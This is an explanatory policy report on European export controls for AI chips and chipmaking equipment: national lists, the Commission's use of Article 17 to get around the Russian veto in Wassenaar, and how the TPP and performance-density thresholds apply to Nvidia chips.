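France adopted its list on public security grounds, according to Hogan Lovells' *France announces new export controls on semi-conductors and quantum equipment and technology*. The French Ministry of the Economy established the list in its *Arrêté du 2 février 2024 relatif aux exportations vers les pays tiers* (2024) and revised it in its *Arrêté du 27 mars 2025 modifiant l'arrêté du 2 février 2024* (2025). Italy's decree requires companies to get permission to export listed items, and also to broker their sale or give technical assistance with them, according to Baker McKenzie's *Italy adopts a national export control list*.

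Quantum computers appear on most of these lists because a large enough one could break widely used encryption. Many designs work only near absolute zero, so governments also listed refrigeration systems that reach such temperatures and chips that function at them.

The German and Finnish entries are so alike that the two governments must have worked from a common text. Both set the same eight thresholds for quantum computers, from 34 qubits with an error rate of at most 1 in 10,000 to 2,000 qubits with any error rate. Both also cover etching machines that remove silicon-germanium at least 100 times faster than silicon. Chipmakers need that selectivity to make the newest transistors, in which they remove layers of silicon-germanium and leave thin sheets of silicon. The Commission noted in the White Paper that some national lists build on discussions in the international regimes, and these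 figures probably originated there.

Exporters still faced different rules in the two countries. Germany exempts the countries covered by EU001, so a German company needs no licence under the national list to send one of these etching machines to Japan. Finland's list applied to every destination outside the EU. Finland also exempted electron microscopes designed to accept standard wafer carriers, the boxes factories use to move wafers, while the German entry has no such exception.

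### Finland's AI chip entry

Finland listed AI chips 14 months before the EU did. Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs' *Act on the Export Control of Dual-Use Items* (2024) sets two conditions, and a chip must meet both. Its Total Processing Performance (TPP), which is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation, must be at least 6,000. The Act gives the example of a chip with two processors, each capable of 200 trillion operations per second at 16 bits:

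2 × 200 × 16 = 6,400

The chip must also be able to exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data per second with other chips, not counting volatile memory. This matters for training large AI models, because operators divide the work among thousands of chips that constantly share results. But a chip with a TPP of 6,400 and a transfer rate of 500 gigabytes per second would need no licence under the Finnish entry, even though it calculates as fast as a chip that does need one.

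Most of Finland's list became redundant when the EU added the same items to Annex I in November 2025. The AI chip entry remained because the EU's version is different. In *Update to EU control list of dual-use items enters into force*, Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs told exporters to use the EU entry number where the EU entry applies, and the Finnish number for a chip that only the national list covers.

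According to *United States liberalises export of high technology products to Finland*, published by Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs, Finland's national control list would help keep sensitive items from undesirable uses and give the country access to technology from countries with similar controls. The United States had imposed controls on corresponding items on 6 September 2024, with an exception for countries that did the same. It added Finland to the exception on 17 September, two days after the Finnish Act took effect. Under the Act, officials must also consider Finland's supply of controlled foreign goods when they decide on a licence. Article 9 does not include access to foreign technology as a ground for a national list, although a government could argue that its security depends on such access.

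### Where the published lists disagree

A company cannot rely on either the Commission's May 2026 information note or its July compilation alone to find out which national lists are in force. The note includes the German entries and refers to the French orders, but Global Sanctions names only Spain, the Netherlands and Finland as contributors to the compilation. For Spain, the note lists ammonium nitrate, equipment for taking control of drones, and surveillance systems, while the compilation also includes quantum computers and chipmaking equipment. For Italy, the note lists only a 2023 decree on aircraft engines and omits the 2024 list, which the University of Liège's *EU autonomous controls on the export of dual-use items* summarises.

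The EU update of November 2025 may explain some of these gaps, since a government has little reason to keep a national entry for something in Annex I. It does not explain the two versions of the Spanish list. Governments may also be choosing whether to offer their lists to others. In the White Paper, the Commission wrote of national lists "proposed for coordination", although Article 9 requires the compilation to contain every national control list in force. If only the compilation triggers Article 10, as the Commission maintains, other governments cannot use that article to follow the omitted German or French entries.

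### Lithuania's list against Russia's war

Lithuania adopted its list in June 2023, within days of the Dutch order, but with the different aim of reducing foreign states' ability to wage war on Ukraine. Armies at war consume large amounts of ordinary equipment, so Lithuania listed whole categories of goods by customs code and set no performance thresholds. The code for integrated circuits covers washing machine controllers as well as AI processors. The list also includes smartphones, ball bearings, lorries, microphones and gas masks.

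Lithuania's measure is a ban, with no licence to apply for, and it covers only goods that leave through the country's road crossings with Belarus and Russia. It can therefore stop a lorry whose declared destination is in Central Asia but whose cargo might never get beyond Russia. A customs officer can enforce it by reading the code on the declaration, whereas the Dutch order requires someone to determine the overlay of a lithography machine. But this simple approach also stops harmless goods, and exporters can avoid the ban by taking another route. Customs codes would be a poor way to control AI chips, because every chip Europe exports would face the same restriction.

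### How a blocked product can leave from another country

Goods move freely within the EU, so a product that cannot be exported from one member state might still be exported from another. The Commission calls this "forum shopping" and illustrated it in the White Paper with a Spanish exporter. Suppose a company in Madrid makes a metal 3D printer that is on Spain's list but not in Annex I. A buyer outside the EU orders one, and Spain refuses the licence.

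The company then sells the printer to a distributor in Portugal. This is trade within the single market, so Spain's export control does not apply. The distributor signs its own contract with the foreign buyer, which makes the distributor the exporter under the Dual-Use Regulation. Portugal has no national controls under Article 9, so the distributor can legally ship the printer from Lisbon, even though Spain would not allow its export from Madrid.

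The Commission feared that companies in countries with controls would lose business to competitors elsewhere in the EU, that foreign buyers would change suppliers, and that some governments would decide not to introduce controls.

Portugal could stop the shipment under Article 10, but its officials would first have to hear about it. The Spanish company does not have to warn them, because EU law requires sellers to mark the paperwork for transfers within the EU only when the goods are in Annex I.

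The Regulation also contains a remedy that the White Paper's example leaves out. Article 11(2) allows a member state to require a licence for a transfer to another member state if three conditions hold:

- the seller or the authority knows that the goods will end up outside the EU
- a direct export would need a licence, and no general or global licence covers it
- nobody will process the goods in the second country

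Spain could not use this power against the sale to Portugal because it is one of 13 member states that have not adopted it. Another 13 have adopted it, and Belgium has in part, although the Flemish government had not yet used its power when it notified the Commission. The power does not cover sellers who do not know the final destination, or those whose customers do some work on the product before exporting it. Hungary applies it only to listed items, so it does not help enforce another member state's national list.

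The White Paper presents forum shopping as a risk but cites no actual case. The risk depends on the product. Advanced Dutch lithography machines are unlikely to be diverted, because only ASML makes them and its engineers have to install them. AI chips are much easier to divert. Most of those in Europe are imported, and Finland's list applies only to exports from Finland, so a distributor could avoid the list by importing the chips into Estonia or Sweden from the start, without needing a sham sale.

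### What governments do not know about each other's controls

The Commission also objected that a government can adopt a list without consulting anyone, even though other countries may bear the consequences. If China challenged the Dutch order at the World Trade Organization, the Commission would have to defend it on behalf of the EU. If China retaliated to make the Dutch withdraw the order, the EU would have to respond under its Anti-Coercion Instrument, a law against economic pressure on member states.

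A government that adopts a control list has no reliable way to find out which other member states apply it. Under Article 10, those states have to report the licences they refuse but not the ones they grant, so the Dutch government, for instance, cannot tell from reported refusals how much of the EU applies its rules. If Poland reports none, it could have approved ten sales, or it could be that no Polish company has tried to make one.

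Exporters have even less information. Most member states told the Commission that they apply the compilation, or plan to, through individual notices like those used for catch-all controls. An authority sends each notice to a particular company and does not publish it. If many companies sell the item, notifying them all takes a lot of work, and the authority may miss some. A company that has received no notice can legally export a product without a licence even if a competitor needs one for the same product.

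According to the White Paper, national law gives some governments no basis for adopting a list under Article 9 and prevents others from publishing general controls under Article 10, so they must write to exporters one by one. The wording of Article 10 encourages that practice because it requires a licence only if the authority has informed the exporter. The Commission evidently believes a public notice can also meet this condition, since it criticised private notices without suggesting that the Regulation requires them.

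### When an exporter only suspects a military use

National rules also differ for items that are on no control list. Article 4(3) lets a member state extend the EU-wide catch-all control to exporters who merely have grounds to suspect one of the uses it covers, such as military use in a country under an arms embargo.

Suppose traders in Helsinki and Tallinn receive the same order for unlisted electronic components. The buyer, a dealer in a country under an arms embargo, will not name its customers and wants delivery to a warehouse beside an arms factory. Neither trader knows that the parts have a military use, but both have reason to suspect it. Finland has adopted Article 4(3), so the Helsinki trader must report the order to the Foreign Ministry. Estonia has not, so the Tallinn trader can ship unless the authorities intervene.

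Sixteen member states now use Article 4(3), counting Belgium, and eleven do not. The European Commission's information note of February 2022 listed eight users, also counting Belgium. Some of the increase comes from new laws, such as the Irish provision that took effect in August 2024. Some of it comes only from better reporting. Italy's provision dates from 2018, but the 2022 note listed none for Italy. The Netherlands was listed as a user in 2022 but not in 2026.

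The wider use of Article 4(3) gives authorities more warning of suspicious orders, but it is a poor substitute for a national list of chips or chipmaking machines. An exporter supplying a commercial data centre or chip factory may have no reason to suspect any of the uses that the catch-all covers, even if a government worries that the facility could later help an army.

### The recommendation of April 2025

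In the White Paper, the Commission proposed to address the lack of consultation with a non-binding recommendation. It planned to adopt one before its term ended in 2024 but did so only in April 2025, as Recommendation (EU) 2025/683. EU Reporter's *EU bolsters economic security with new recommendation on export controls* describes it as the product of close collaboration with the Council. National ministers approved the annex that sets out the procedure.

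Under the Council of the European Union's *Annex to the Commission Recommendation on coordination of national control lists* (2025), a government considering a control list should tell the others what risk it has identified and which controls it has in mind. It can also include the likely effect on European companies, if known. Governments with similar concerns should draft their lists together. Before adopting a list, the government should circulate a written draft so that the Commission and the other member states can comment. It should consider their comments but does not have to follow them. Governments that have worked together should try to adopt and notify their lists at the same time, which would shorten the period in which a product can still be exported through a neighbouring country.

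The annex also asks governments to write entries in the style of the international regimes, with objective technical limits and a code for each item. Lithuania's customs-code list would not fit that model. After adoption, governments should exchange information on how the controls are working and on any measures they have taken under Article 10. Governments that followed this advice would tell other member states about take-up, which the Regulation does not require them to do.

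Member states accepted all this only "on a voluntary basis", a phrase that appears in eight of the annex's fifteen paragraphs. The Commission had intended to issue formal opinions when a national list affected the security of several countries or the interests of the EU, but the annex provides only for comments. It does not help governments that lack the legal power to adopt a list, and it does not require governments to publish the notices they send to exporters.

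Public documents offer little evidence of whether governments use the procedure. The annex requires the relevant groups to keep their discussions confidential, and neither the published lists nor the Commission's information note record whether a government circulated a draft. The French revision of March 2025 and the second Dutch extension, which took effect on 1 April, came too early to test the procedure. Governments have since had less need for new lists because the EU moved many of their shared items into Annex I in November 2025. The matching German and Finnish thresholds do not show that the procedure worked, because Finland adopted its version seven months before the recommendation existed.

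## How did the EU come to list chips without international agreement?

The EU put AI chips and more chipmaking machines on its common list in November 2025 without a decision by any international regime. Its member states had told the Commission that they were all committed to controlling these items, and the Commission treated those commitments as sufficient under Article 17 of the Dual-Use Regulation. The Commission used the same method for a second group of items in 2026. The two updates replaced many differing national entries with common ones, but they depend on a reading of Article 17 that no court appears to have examined.

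### How one country can keep an item off the EU list

A new Wassenaar entry normally starts as a proposal from one government. Experts from the 42 members negotiate the wording, and the annual plenary meeting in Vienna adopts it if no member objects. Until 2025, an objection there also kept an item off Annex I, even if all 26 EU governments that belong to Wassenaar supported it.

Russia has been using this power to veto new entries, according to a June 2026 briefing by SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict. Members have discussed controls on quantum computers, semiconductors and 3D printing, but they have failed to adopt several major proposals since 2022.

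The other members cannot expel Russia, because that would also require consensus. WorldECR's *US, allies explore Russia’s exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime* (2024) summarises a CSIS analysis of "Wassenaar minus one", the idea of excluding Russia or carrying on without it. American and European officials discussed this in January 2024. CSIS expected Russia to stay, partly to keep vetoing proposals that might harm its interests. Some members had already begun to adopt similar controls outside the arrangement.

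Wassenaar members still agree on smaller changes. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) reports new wording on lasers, cameras and seabed surveying equipment. Members also removed underwater vision and lighting systems from the list because these no longer had military significance. The Commission deleted the same systems from Annex I almost a year later.

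### How good is the evidence against Russia?

The evidence that Russia blocks new controls is fairly strong, but little of it concerns chips. The Wassenaar Arrangement publishes the changes its members adopt, but not failed proposals or which countries opposed them. The chair's statement for 2025 does not mention a veto.

In the analysis in its 2024 White Paper, the European Commission wrote only that Russia was reported to be obstructing the regimes, but in the proposals it stated as fact that "certain members, in particular Russia" had blocked new items. For the claim about emerging technologies, it cited only the Senate testimony of Kevin Wolf, a former American export control official. *The multilateral export control regimes*, Brockmann and Héau's chapter in SIPRI's 2024 yearbook, cites two other officials. Alan Estevez, then in charge of US export controls, spoke at a public event about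 Russia blocking American proposals on quantum technology. The only one of these statements about chipmaking was a prediction by Schreinemacher, the Dutch trade minister, who thought in March 2023 that a planned proposal on chipmaking equipment was unlikely to win consensus and that Russia might block it.

Later accounts are more definite about Russia's role. The explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/* (2025), the September 2025 text of the list update, attributes the small number of list changes in 2024 to Russia's behaviour. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, from its 2026 yearbook, says a Russian veto blocked several Wassenaar proposals. EU governments attend the Wassenaar meetings, so they would know if this account were false, but they also have an interest in blaming Russia. No public record shows whether other members shared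 Russia's objections.

Russia may not be the only cause. Brockmann and Héau note that technology changes so quickly that a proposed limit can be partly out of date before members agree on it. The United States has also become less involved. In March 2025, according to SIPRI, the US Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings and cut back contacts with foreign governments. Some items the EU later listed might therefore have failed to win agreement even without a Russian veto. The cause matters less for the EU's legal position than the fact that the Commission had no regime decision to put into Annex I.

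### Two ways around the veto

The White Paper proposed that the EU adopt the controls its member states had supported in the regimes but other regime members had blocked. Under one option, the Commission would propose a law, which Parliament and the Council would both have to adopt under the ordinary legislative procedure. Under the other, it would adopt a delegated act, if member states could confirm that they had taken on international commitments to control the items.

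A law would have been legally safer, because Parliament and the Council wrote the conditions in Article 17 and can change them. But it would have been slow, since they took more than four years to agree on the Dual-Use Regulation and a limit on chip performance can become outdated much faster. They could also have rewritten the technical entries while negotiating a law, whereas they can only accept or reject a delegated act.

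In May 2024, the Council of the European Union's *Council Conclusions on the White Paper on Export Controls* (2024) called ordinary legislation "unsuitable" because it could not reflect the commitments in an efficient and sustainable way. Ministers invited the Commission to analyse with the member states whether Article 17 could be the basis for a delegated act. They were asking about a power the Commission already had, although Export Compliance Daily's *EU Pursuing New Law to Adopt Wassenaar Controls Vetoed by Russia* (2024) described the invitation as a request for a new law.

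The Council attached two qualifications. Member states had to have accepted the commitments within the regimes and as members of them, and the Commission was to add the items only "temporarily". In a footnote, the Council distinguished this idea from the current use of Article 17 to incorporate controls that the regimes had agreed. Ministers evidently did not think the legal question was settled.

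Governments continued to adopt national lists in the meantime. The German government adopted its list to promote new technologies while preventing their uncontrolled spread for military purposes, according to its *Einundzwanzigste Verordnung zur Änderung der Außenwirtschaftsverordnung* (2024).

### From commitments to Annex I

On 23 May 2025, the member states told the Commission that they had all accepted further commitments to control additional items. The Commission sent the relevant documents to Parliament and the Council on 5 June. A week later it consulted the Dual-Use Coordination Group, in which every member state has a representative.

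The Commission adopted the delegated act on 8 September, and Parliament had until 8 November to object, according to WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025). Neither Parliament nor the Council stopped it, and it took effect on 15 November, the day after it was published as the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025).

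The Commission acted without international consensus for the first time since the invasion of Ukraine, according to a Financial Times report cited in Holland High Tech's *EU takes over export control of dual-use technologies to bypass Russian blockade*. The act combined changes that the regimes had agreed in 2024 with items they had not agreed. The University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* (2025) explains that the regimes could not agree on these items unanimously. The additions included AI chips, quantum computers and chipmaking equipment.

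The next update followed the same course. The Austrian Parliament's *2026 Update of the EU Dual Use Control List* (2026), an entry in its database of EU documents, links a draft to a meeting of the Council's working party on dual-use goods on 27 January 2026. Member states notified further commitments on 15 April, and a revised draft is dated 16 April. Mondaq (2026) reports that the Commission adopted the act on 14 September. According to the National Law Review (2026), it took effect as Delegated Regulation 2026/2288 on 20 November and extended the controls to more data-centre chips and chipmaking equipment.

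| Step | First update | Second update |
|---|---|---|
| Member states notify commitments | 23 May 2025 | 15 April 2026 |
| Commission adopts the delegated act | 8 September 2025 | 14 September 2026 |
| Publication | 14 November 2025 | 19 November 2026 |
| Entry into force | 15 November 2025 | 20 November 2026 |

The January draft came eleven weeks before the commitments. Its contents are not public, but if it already included the additional items, governments chose entries for the EU list first and then made the commitments to support them. Article 17 is based on the opposite order, in which the Commission updates the list because member states have already accepted commitments.

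In the second update, the changes that the regimes had agreed by consensus relaxed many older limits, for instance on industrial lasers and batteries, and tightened a few. The items based on member states' commitments mostly added new controls.

The new method avoids Russia's veto in Vienna but may give one to every EU government. In 2025 the Commission could point to commitments from all 27 member states. If it needs all of them, any government can block an item by refusing to commit. Article 17 refers to "Member States" without specifying all of them, and it is unclear what the Commission would do if one refused. A government that changes its mind after the Commission has adopted an act cannot block it alone, because the Council can object only by a qualified majority. Parliament can object only by a majority of all its members.

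The 2025 act has no expiry date, although the Council had suggested making the new entries temporary. They remain in force until the Commission amends or removes them. The entries also affect exports to Russia immediately, because EU sanctions prohibit the export of Annex I items there, with some exceptions. The National Law Review notes that the 2026 additions came under that ban on the day they took effect.

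### Does a commitment without consensus satisfy Article 17?

Article 17 requires the Commission to amend Annex I in conformity with commitments that member states "have accepted as members of" the regimes or by ratifying treaties. The disagreement is over what "as members" means. On the Commission's reading, France, for example, can accept a commitment as a member by promising to control an item that Wassenaar has not listed. On a narrower reading, it can do so only through Wassenaar's own procedure, which requires consensus.

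The Commission's published defence of its reading is very short. It stated in the explanatory memorandum that its power extends to commitments that member states have made as Wassenaar members but that are not yet on the Wassenaar list. It did not explain why, or say what form the commitments took or to whom the governments had made them.

The Regulation's wording gives this reading some support. The condition for amending Annex I does not mention consensus or decisions by a regime. The next paragraph, on general licences, refers to commitments under the regimes "such as amendments to control lists", which implies that a commitment can take other forms. The European Parliament and Council also cited the need for a swift response to technological developments as a reason for delegating the power to amend the annex.

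The member states' promises are political commitments, but Wassenaar decisions, which each government implements through its own law, are not legally binding either.

Cyprus does not belong to Wassenaar, so it cannot have accepted anything as a member. But Annex I already required Cyprus to control items that Wassenaar's members had agreed on without it. Eight member states, including Cyprus, are also outside the Missile Technology Control Regime and must still control the missile technology in Annex I. Article 17 therefore cannot require every member state to belong to the regime concerned.

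A more serious objection rests on Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Under it, Parliament and the Council may let the Commission amend only non-essential parts of a law, and they must define the scope of that power. The requirement for a regime decision set a clear limit, because neither the Commission nor the EU governments could meet it on their own. If a notification from the governments is enough, they and the Commission can list whatever they agree on, and Parliament's only formal power is to reject the whole act.

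The Commission's earlier statements support this objection. It wrote in the White Paper that the EU lacked the legal provisions to adopt uniform controls independently of the regimes, except in very limited areas such as surveillance technology. It proposed the delegated act in the same document, so it presumably thought that controls based on member states' commitments would not be independent in this sense, but a court might ask why not.

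The Commission's case is strongest for an item that a government proposed in Wassenaar, that experts there examined, and that every EU member of the group supported. A commitment to control that item is connected to the regime and lacks only the final agreement. The case is much weaker for an item that nobody proposed there, because the governments would be acting as Wassenaar members in name only. SIPRI says the EU adopted controls on items that members had proposed and discussed in Wassenaar, which supports the Commission's case for the 2025 additions as a group. But neither the 2025 regulation nor its explanatory memorandum identifies which entries have that history. There is even less public evidence for the 2026 additions.

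### Who could take the Commission to court?

A member state, Parliament or the Council has about two months from a delegated act's publication, plus a short extension under the court's rules, to ask the EU's Court of Justice to annul it. That period has ended for the 2025 act and runs into early 2027 for the 2026 act. None of them has much reason to sue, since the governments accepted the commitments and the two institutions blocked neither act.

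An exporter has more reason to sue but would find it harder to bring a case directly. It would have to show that the listing itself affects it, and the judges might find that the harm comes from a national authority's decision on its licence. The exporter could instead wait until it is refused a licence and challenge the refusal in a national court, which could ask the Court of Justice whether the Annex I entry is valid. A company prosecuted for exporting without a licence could also argue in its defence that the entry is invalid.

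The two 1995 judgments on export controls and EU trade policy arose from national proceedings of this kind. Werner was a company's lawsuit against the German government, and Leifer was a criminal case against three people.

An exporter's potential gain from a court challenge would depend on where it is based. If the court annulled the entry for a Dutch lithography machine, the Netherlands could put the machine back on its national list under Article 9. In a country without a national list, an exporter would no longer need a licence unless the authorities intervened in a particular sale. An exporter might also prefer applying for a licence, which it may well receive, to spending years arguing that it does not need one.

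### How the Commission kept its power

The Commission could not have adopted the 2026 update if its delegated power had lapsed. The power's first five-year term ended in September 2026, less than a week before the Commission adopted the update.

The power renewed automatically, because neither Parliament nor the Council appears to have objected by the deadline of about 9 June 2026. The Commission's report on its use of the power was due six months before that deadline but came out on 24 July, more than six weeks after it. The Commission still argued in the report that there was a "clear need" to extend the power for another five years.

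The delay probably does not invalidate the renewal, because Article 18 does not make renewal conditional on receiving the report. But the two institutions lost a chance to discuss the Commission's new use of Article 17 when they could most easily have withdrawn the power. The report would not have helped them much even if it had arrived on time. It is two pages long, mostly lists the seven acts, and mentions the member states' additional commitments only in passing, without discussing whether Article 17 covers them.

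The new term lasts until September 2031. Parliament or the Council can revoke the power at any time, but doing so would not remove items already in Annex I.

### Do close partners control the same items?

Because the EU listed these items without a Wassenaar decision, its main competitors are not committed to the same controls, and each partner decides for itself what to list. SIPRI warns that adopting controls outside the regimes disrupts members' decades of shared work assessing technologies and coordinating national rules. Much of the EU's list began in Wassenaar discussions, which is one reason it overlaps, though not completely, with its partners' lists.

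Norway comes closest to copying the EU. It uses the EU list as List II of its own export control regulation, but its government must amend the regulation each time the EU list changes. According to Mondaq, Norway would probably adopt the 2026 additions after they took effect in the EU, so for a time the EU list would include items that Norway's did not.

The United States acted before the EU on most of these technologies. It restricted advanced chips and chipmaking equipment in October 2022 and added quantum computers and other items in September 2024. Its chip controls mainly target China and other countries of concern. The EU requires a licence for every destination outside the Union but exempts many exports to close partners through EU001. The United States and the EU can therefore treat the same buyer differently even when both list the same chip.

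Japan adopted controls on chipmaking equipment on 23 May 2023, and EU governments notified their first commitments on 23 May 2025. Japan's controls match part of the EU's list but do not by themselves cover AI chips.

According to the UK government's *UK Strategic Export Controls 2025*, exports from Northern Ireland come under the EU's Dual-Use Regulation, while exports from Great Britain come under a British list based on the EU's older 2009 regulation. New Annex I entries therefore apply automatically only in Northern Ireland, and British ministers decide whether to follow each EU change in Great Britain. Many of the same items need a licence in both places because the British government added its own controls on quantum computers and some semiconductor technology in April 2024.

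These differences matter because EU001 covers all four countries. If one of them does not control an item, a buyer there may be able to re-export it to a destination for which an EU exporter would have needed an individual licence.

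## Which chips, computers and chipmaking machines now need an EU licence?

The version of Annex I that took effect on 20 November 2026 requires a licence for the main chips that companies use to train large AI models, for any computer that contains one, and for many of the machines that make these chips. Most of these requirements come from the 500-series. Its first sixteen entry numbers appeared in November 2025, and thirteen of them concern electronics or computers, according to the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025). The 2026 update extended the series and, according to the National Law Review, narrowed it in only one place, so the other 2025 limits still apply.

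The new entries continue the numbering of the consensus entries. For general-purpose chips, the last consensus entry is 3A001.a.14 and the first new one is 3A501.a.15. For chipmaking equipment, the numbering continues from 3B001.j to 3B501.k. Whoever drafted the new entries apparently meant them to fit into the Wassenaar list. This supports the Commission's argument that the controls grew out of that forum, but it does not prove that any government proposed a particular entry there.

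### Measuring a chip's computing power

The main threshold, in entry 3A501.a.16, uses the same measure as Finland's list, Total Processing Performance. The EU text expresses it in multiply-and-add steps, in which a chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third:

TPP = 2 × multiply-and-add steps per second (in trillions) × bit length

The 2 is there because the industry counts each step as two operations. Manufacturers usually quote a speed that already includes this doubling, so an exporter can normally multiply the speed on the datasheet by the bit length. A chip that handles 8-bit numbers typically processes them twice as fast as 16-bit numbers, and multiplying by the bit length evens this out.

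The European Commission's 2025 text adds rules for calculating TPP. The exporter must use the highest speed that the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure, add up all the processing units on the chip, and take whichever bit length gives the highest total. The exporter must leave out "sparsity", a technique in which the chip skips multiplications by zero. Nvidia's headline figures often include sparsity, which doubles the speed, so an exporter who relies on them could calculate twice the correct TPP.

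A chip with a TPP of 6,000 or more needs a licence. The Commission's explanatory note in the 2025 text gives two examples of chips at that threshold. A speed of 750 trillion operations per second at 8 bits does give 6,000, but the other example, 300 trillion at 16 bits, gives only 4,800. The American rule uses the same 16-bit example for its own threshold of 4,800, so the EU's drafters probably adapted the American note and forgot to change 300 to 375.

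Unlike Finland's national entry, the EU entry sets no minimum speed for data exchange between chips. Based on these thresholds, the EU entry appears to cover every chip that the Finnish entry covers.

### Performance density and the lower band

A threshold for total computing power gives manufacturers an incentive to sell smaller chips. Nvidia's H100, for example, has a TPP of about 15,800. If a company split the design into three equal chips, each would have a TPP of about 5,300, below the threshold, and a buyer could connect three of them to get the same peak computing power. Data would move somewhat more slowly between these chips than within one H100, but AI data centres already link thousands of chips.

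The 2026 update addressed this with a second test:

performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimetres

A chip can contain several dies, each a single piece of silicon. Only logic dies with non-planar transistors count. These transistors stand up from the surface of the silicon instead of lying flat in it, and chipmakers have used them for most advanced logic chips since about the 16/14-nanometre generation. Memory dies packaged alongside an AI processor do not count, so a manufacturer cannot lower the density by adding memory.

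A chip now also needs a licence if its TPP is at least 1,600 but below 6,000 and its performance density is at least 5.92. Each third of the H100 would keep the original's density of about 19, so all three would now need a licence. If the company instead split the design into ten chips, each would have a TPP of just under 1,600 and need no licence, but the design would need far more connections.

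The lower band applies only to chips designed for data centres, a condition the upper band does not have. According to the National Law Review, a data centre is defined broadly as a facility that centrally houses and runs equipment for storing, processing or transmitting data.

### Classifying real chips

Nvidia's H100, in the version for large servers, performs 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers without sparsity:

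1,979 × 8 = 15,832

That is more than twice the 6,000 threshold, so the H100 has needed an EU licence since November 2025, whatever its density.

The L4 is a much smaller data-centre card, which companies use to run AI models and process video. Its 8-bit speed is 242.5 trillion operations per second, and its die measures about 295 square millimetres:

242.5 × 8 = 1,940

1,940 ÷ 295 ≈ 6.6

The L4 has an eighth of the H100's computing power, but its performance density is high enough to put it in the lower band, so it has needed a licence since 20 November 2026.

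Nvidia designed the H20 for Chinese customers after the United States tightened its rules in October 2023. It uses a die of the same size as the H100's, 814 square millimetres, but with much of the computing capacity switched off, which leaves 296 trillion operations per second at 8 bits:

296 × 8 = 2,368

2,368 ÷ 814 ≈ 2.9

The H20 has more computing power than the L4 but needs no licence under Annex I, because its density is less than half the limit of 5.92. A chip with a die as large as the H20's would need a TPP of about 4,820 to reach that limit.

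The American thresholds of October 2023 use the same two measures. They cover any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, and data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. The table shows how both sets of rules apply to the three chips and three other Nvidia products.

| Chip | Main market | TPP | Density | EU licence requirement | Above the main American thresholds? |
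|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Data centres | 15,832 | 19.4 | Since November 2025 | Yes |
| RTX 5090 | Gaming | 6,704 | 8.9 | Since November 2025 | Yes |
| RTX 4090 | Gaming | 5,285 | 8.7 | None | Yes |
| A100 | Data centres | 4,992 | 6.0 | Since November 2026 | Yes |
| H20 | Data centres | 2,368 | 2.9 | None | No |
| L4 | Data centres | 1,940 | 6.6 | Since November 2026 | Yes |

The A100 shows how much the lower band changed. It was Nvidia's leading AI chip from 2020 until the H100 replaced it, and one of the chips the United States set out to restrict in 2022. Its TPP was about 1,000 points too low for the EU's first list. The second list includes it, but only narrowly, based on its density of 6.04.

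A shop that exports an RTX 5090 gaming card for someone's home computer needs a licence, because the upper band covers every chip with enough computing power. Neither band covers the RTX 4090. Its computing power is below the upper band's threshold of 6,000, and the lower band exempts it because Nvidia did not design it for data centres, even though it is far denser than an A100. Buyers can still install exempt gaming cards in servers, so anyone who accepts their smaller memory and slower connections can get around the lower band.

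### How close are the American thresholds?

At the highest performance levels, the EU and American rules now cover almost the same single-die data-centre chips. Today's lithography machines can print a die of at most about 858 square millimetres in one exposure, and a die of that size reaches a density of 5.92 at a TPP of 5,079. A single-die chip could therefore meet the American TPP threshold of 4,800 without meeting either EU test only if its die were larger than 811 square millimetres and its TPP were below 5,079.

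Chips assembled from several dies can reach a higher TPP without needing an EU licence. For example, one with 1,100 square millimetres of logic and a TPP of 5,900 would have a density of about 5.4 and need no EU licence, even though its TPP is well above the American limit.

The larger difference is that the US has a second tier with no equivalent in the EU list. It covers data-centre chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, and those with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. Nvidia's A30, an older data-centre card with a TPP of 2,640 and a density of about 3.2, falls into this tier but outside Annex I. The H20 is just below it on both measures, almost certainly by design.

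The US government closed that gap for the H20 in April 2025 by requiring Nvidia to get a licence to sell the chip to China. It applied the same requirement to other chips that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or its connections to other chips. Memory bandwidth matters because a chip running a large language model has to read the model from memory repeatedly to generate an answer, and often spends more time waiting for data than calculating. The H20 is a poor chip for training, but it works well for answering users because it can read about 4 terabytes per second, compared with 3.35 for the H100.

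TPP and performance density don't measure memory, so the EU's thresholds restrict training AI models more effectively than running them. Running models accounts for a growing share of AI computing.

### Computers, boards and products with a chip inside

Most customers buy AI chips already built into a card, server or rack, so entry 4A507 covers computers, electronic assemblies and components that contain at least one chip above the 2025 threshold. A server with eight H100s needs a licence, and so does a workstation with one. The 2026 update extended these controls to equipment containing chips in the lower band, and to analogue computers, which represent numbers by physical quantities such as voltages. Annex I also covers used goods, so a company that replaces its H100s needs a licence to sell the old ones abroad.

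Before 2025, Annex I measured computers by Adjusted Peak Performance, which counts only additions and multiplications on numbers of at least 64 bits. Scientists need that precision to simulate weather or nuclear explosions, but AI models work well with 16 or 8 bits. A processor that cannot handle 64-bit numbers scores zero, however fast it is. The entry based on Adjusted Peak Performance still applies alongside the new one.

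Another old entry lists "neural network integrated circuits" without any performance threshold, so read literally, it might cover every AI chip. In 2025 the European Commission added a note to it that refers readers to 3A501.a.16 for chips with a TPP of 6,000 or more. The Commission probably doesn't think the old entry covers every AI chip, because it would then have had little reason to create that threshold.

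It is harder to classify a product that contains a controlled chip but is not a computer in the ordinary sense, such as a medical scanner that processes images with an H100. A general note to Annex I is meant to stop exporters from avoiding the controls by shipping a controlled component inside another product. The exporter must judge whether the chip is the product's principal element, considering its quantity, value and technical importance, and whether someone could feasibly remove it. One H100 in a scanner worth over a million euros probably would not be the principal element, but a large number of them in a cheap cabinet would.

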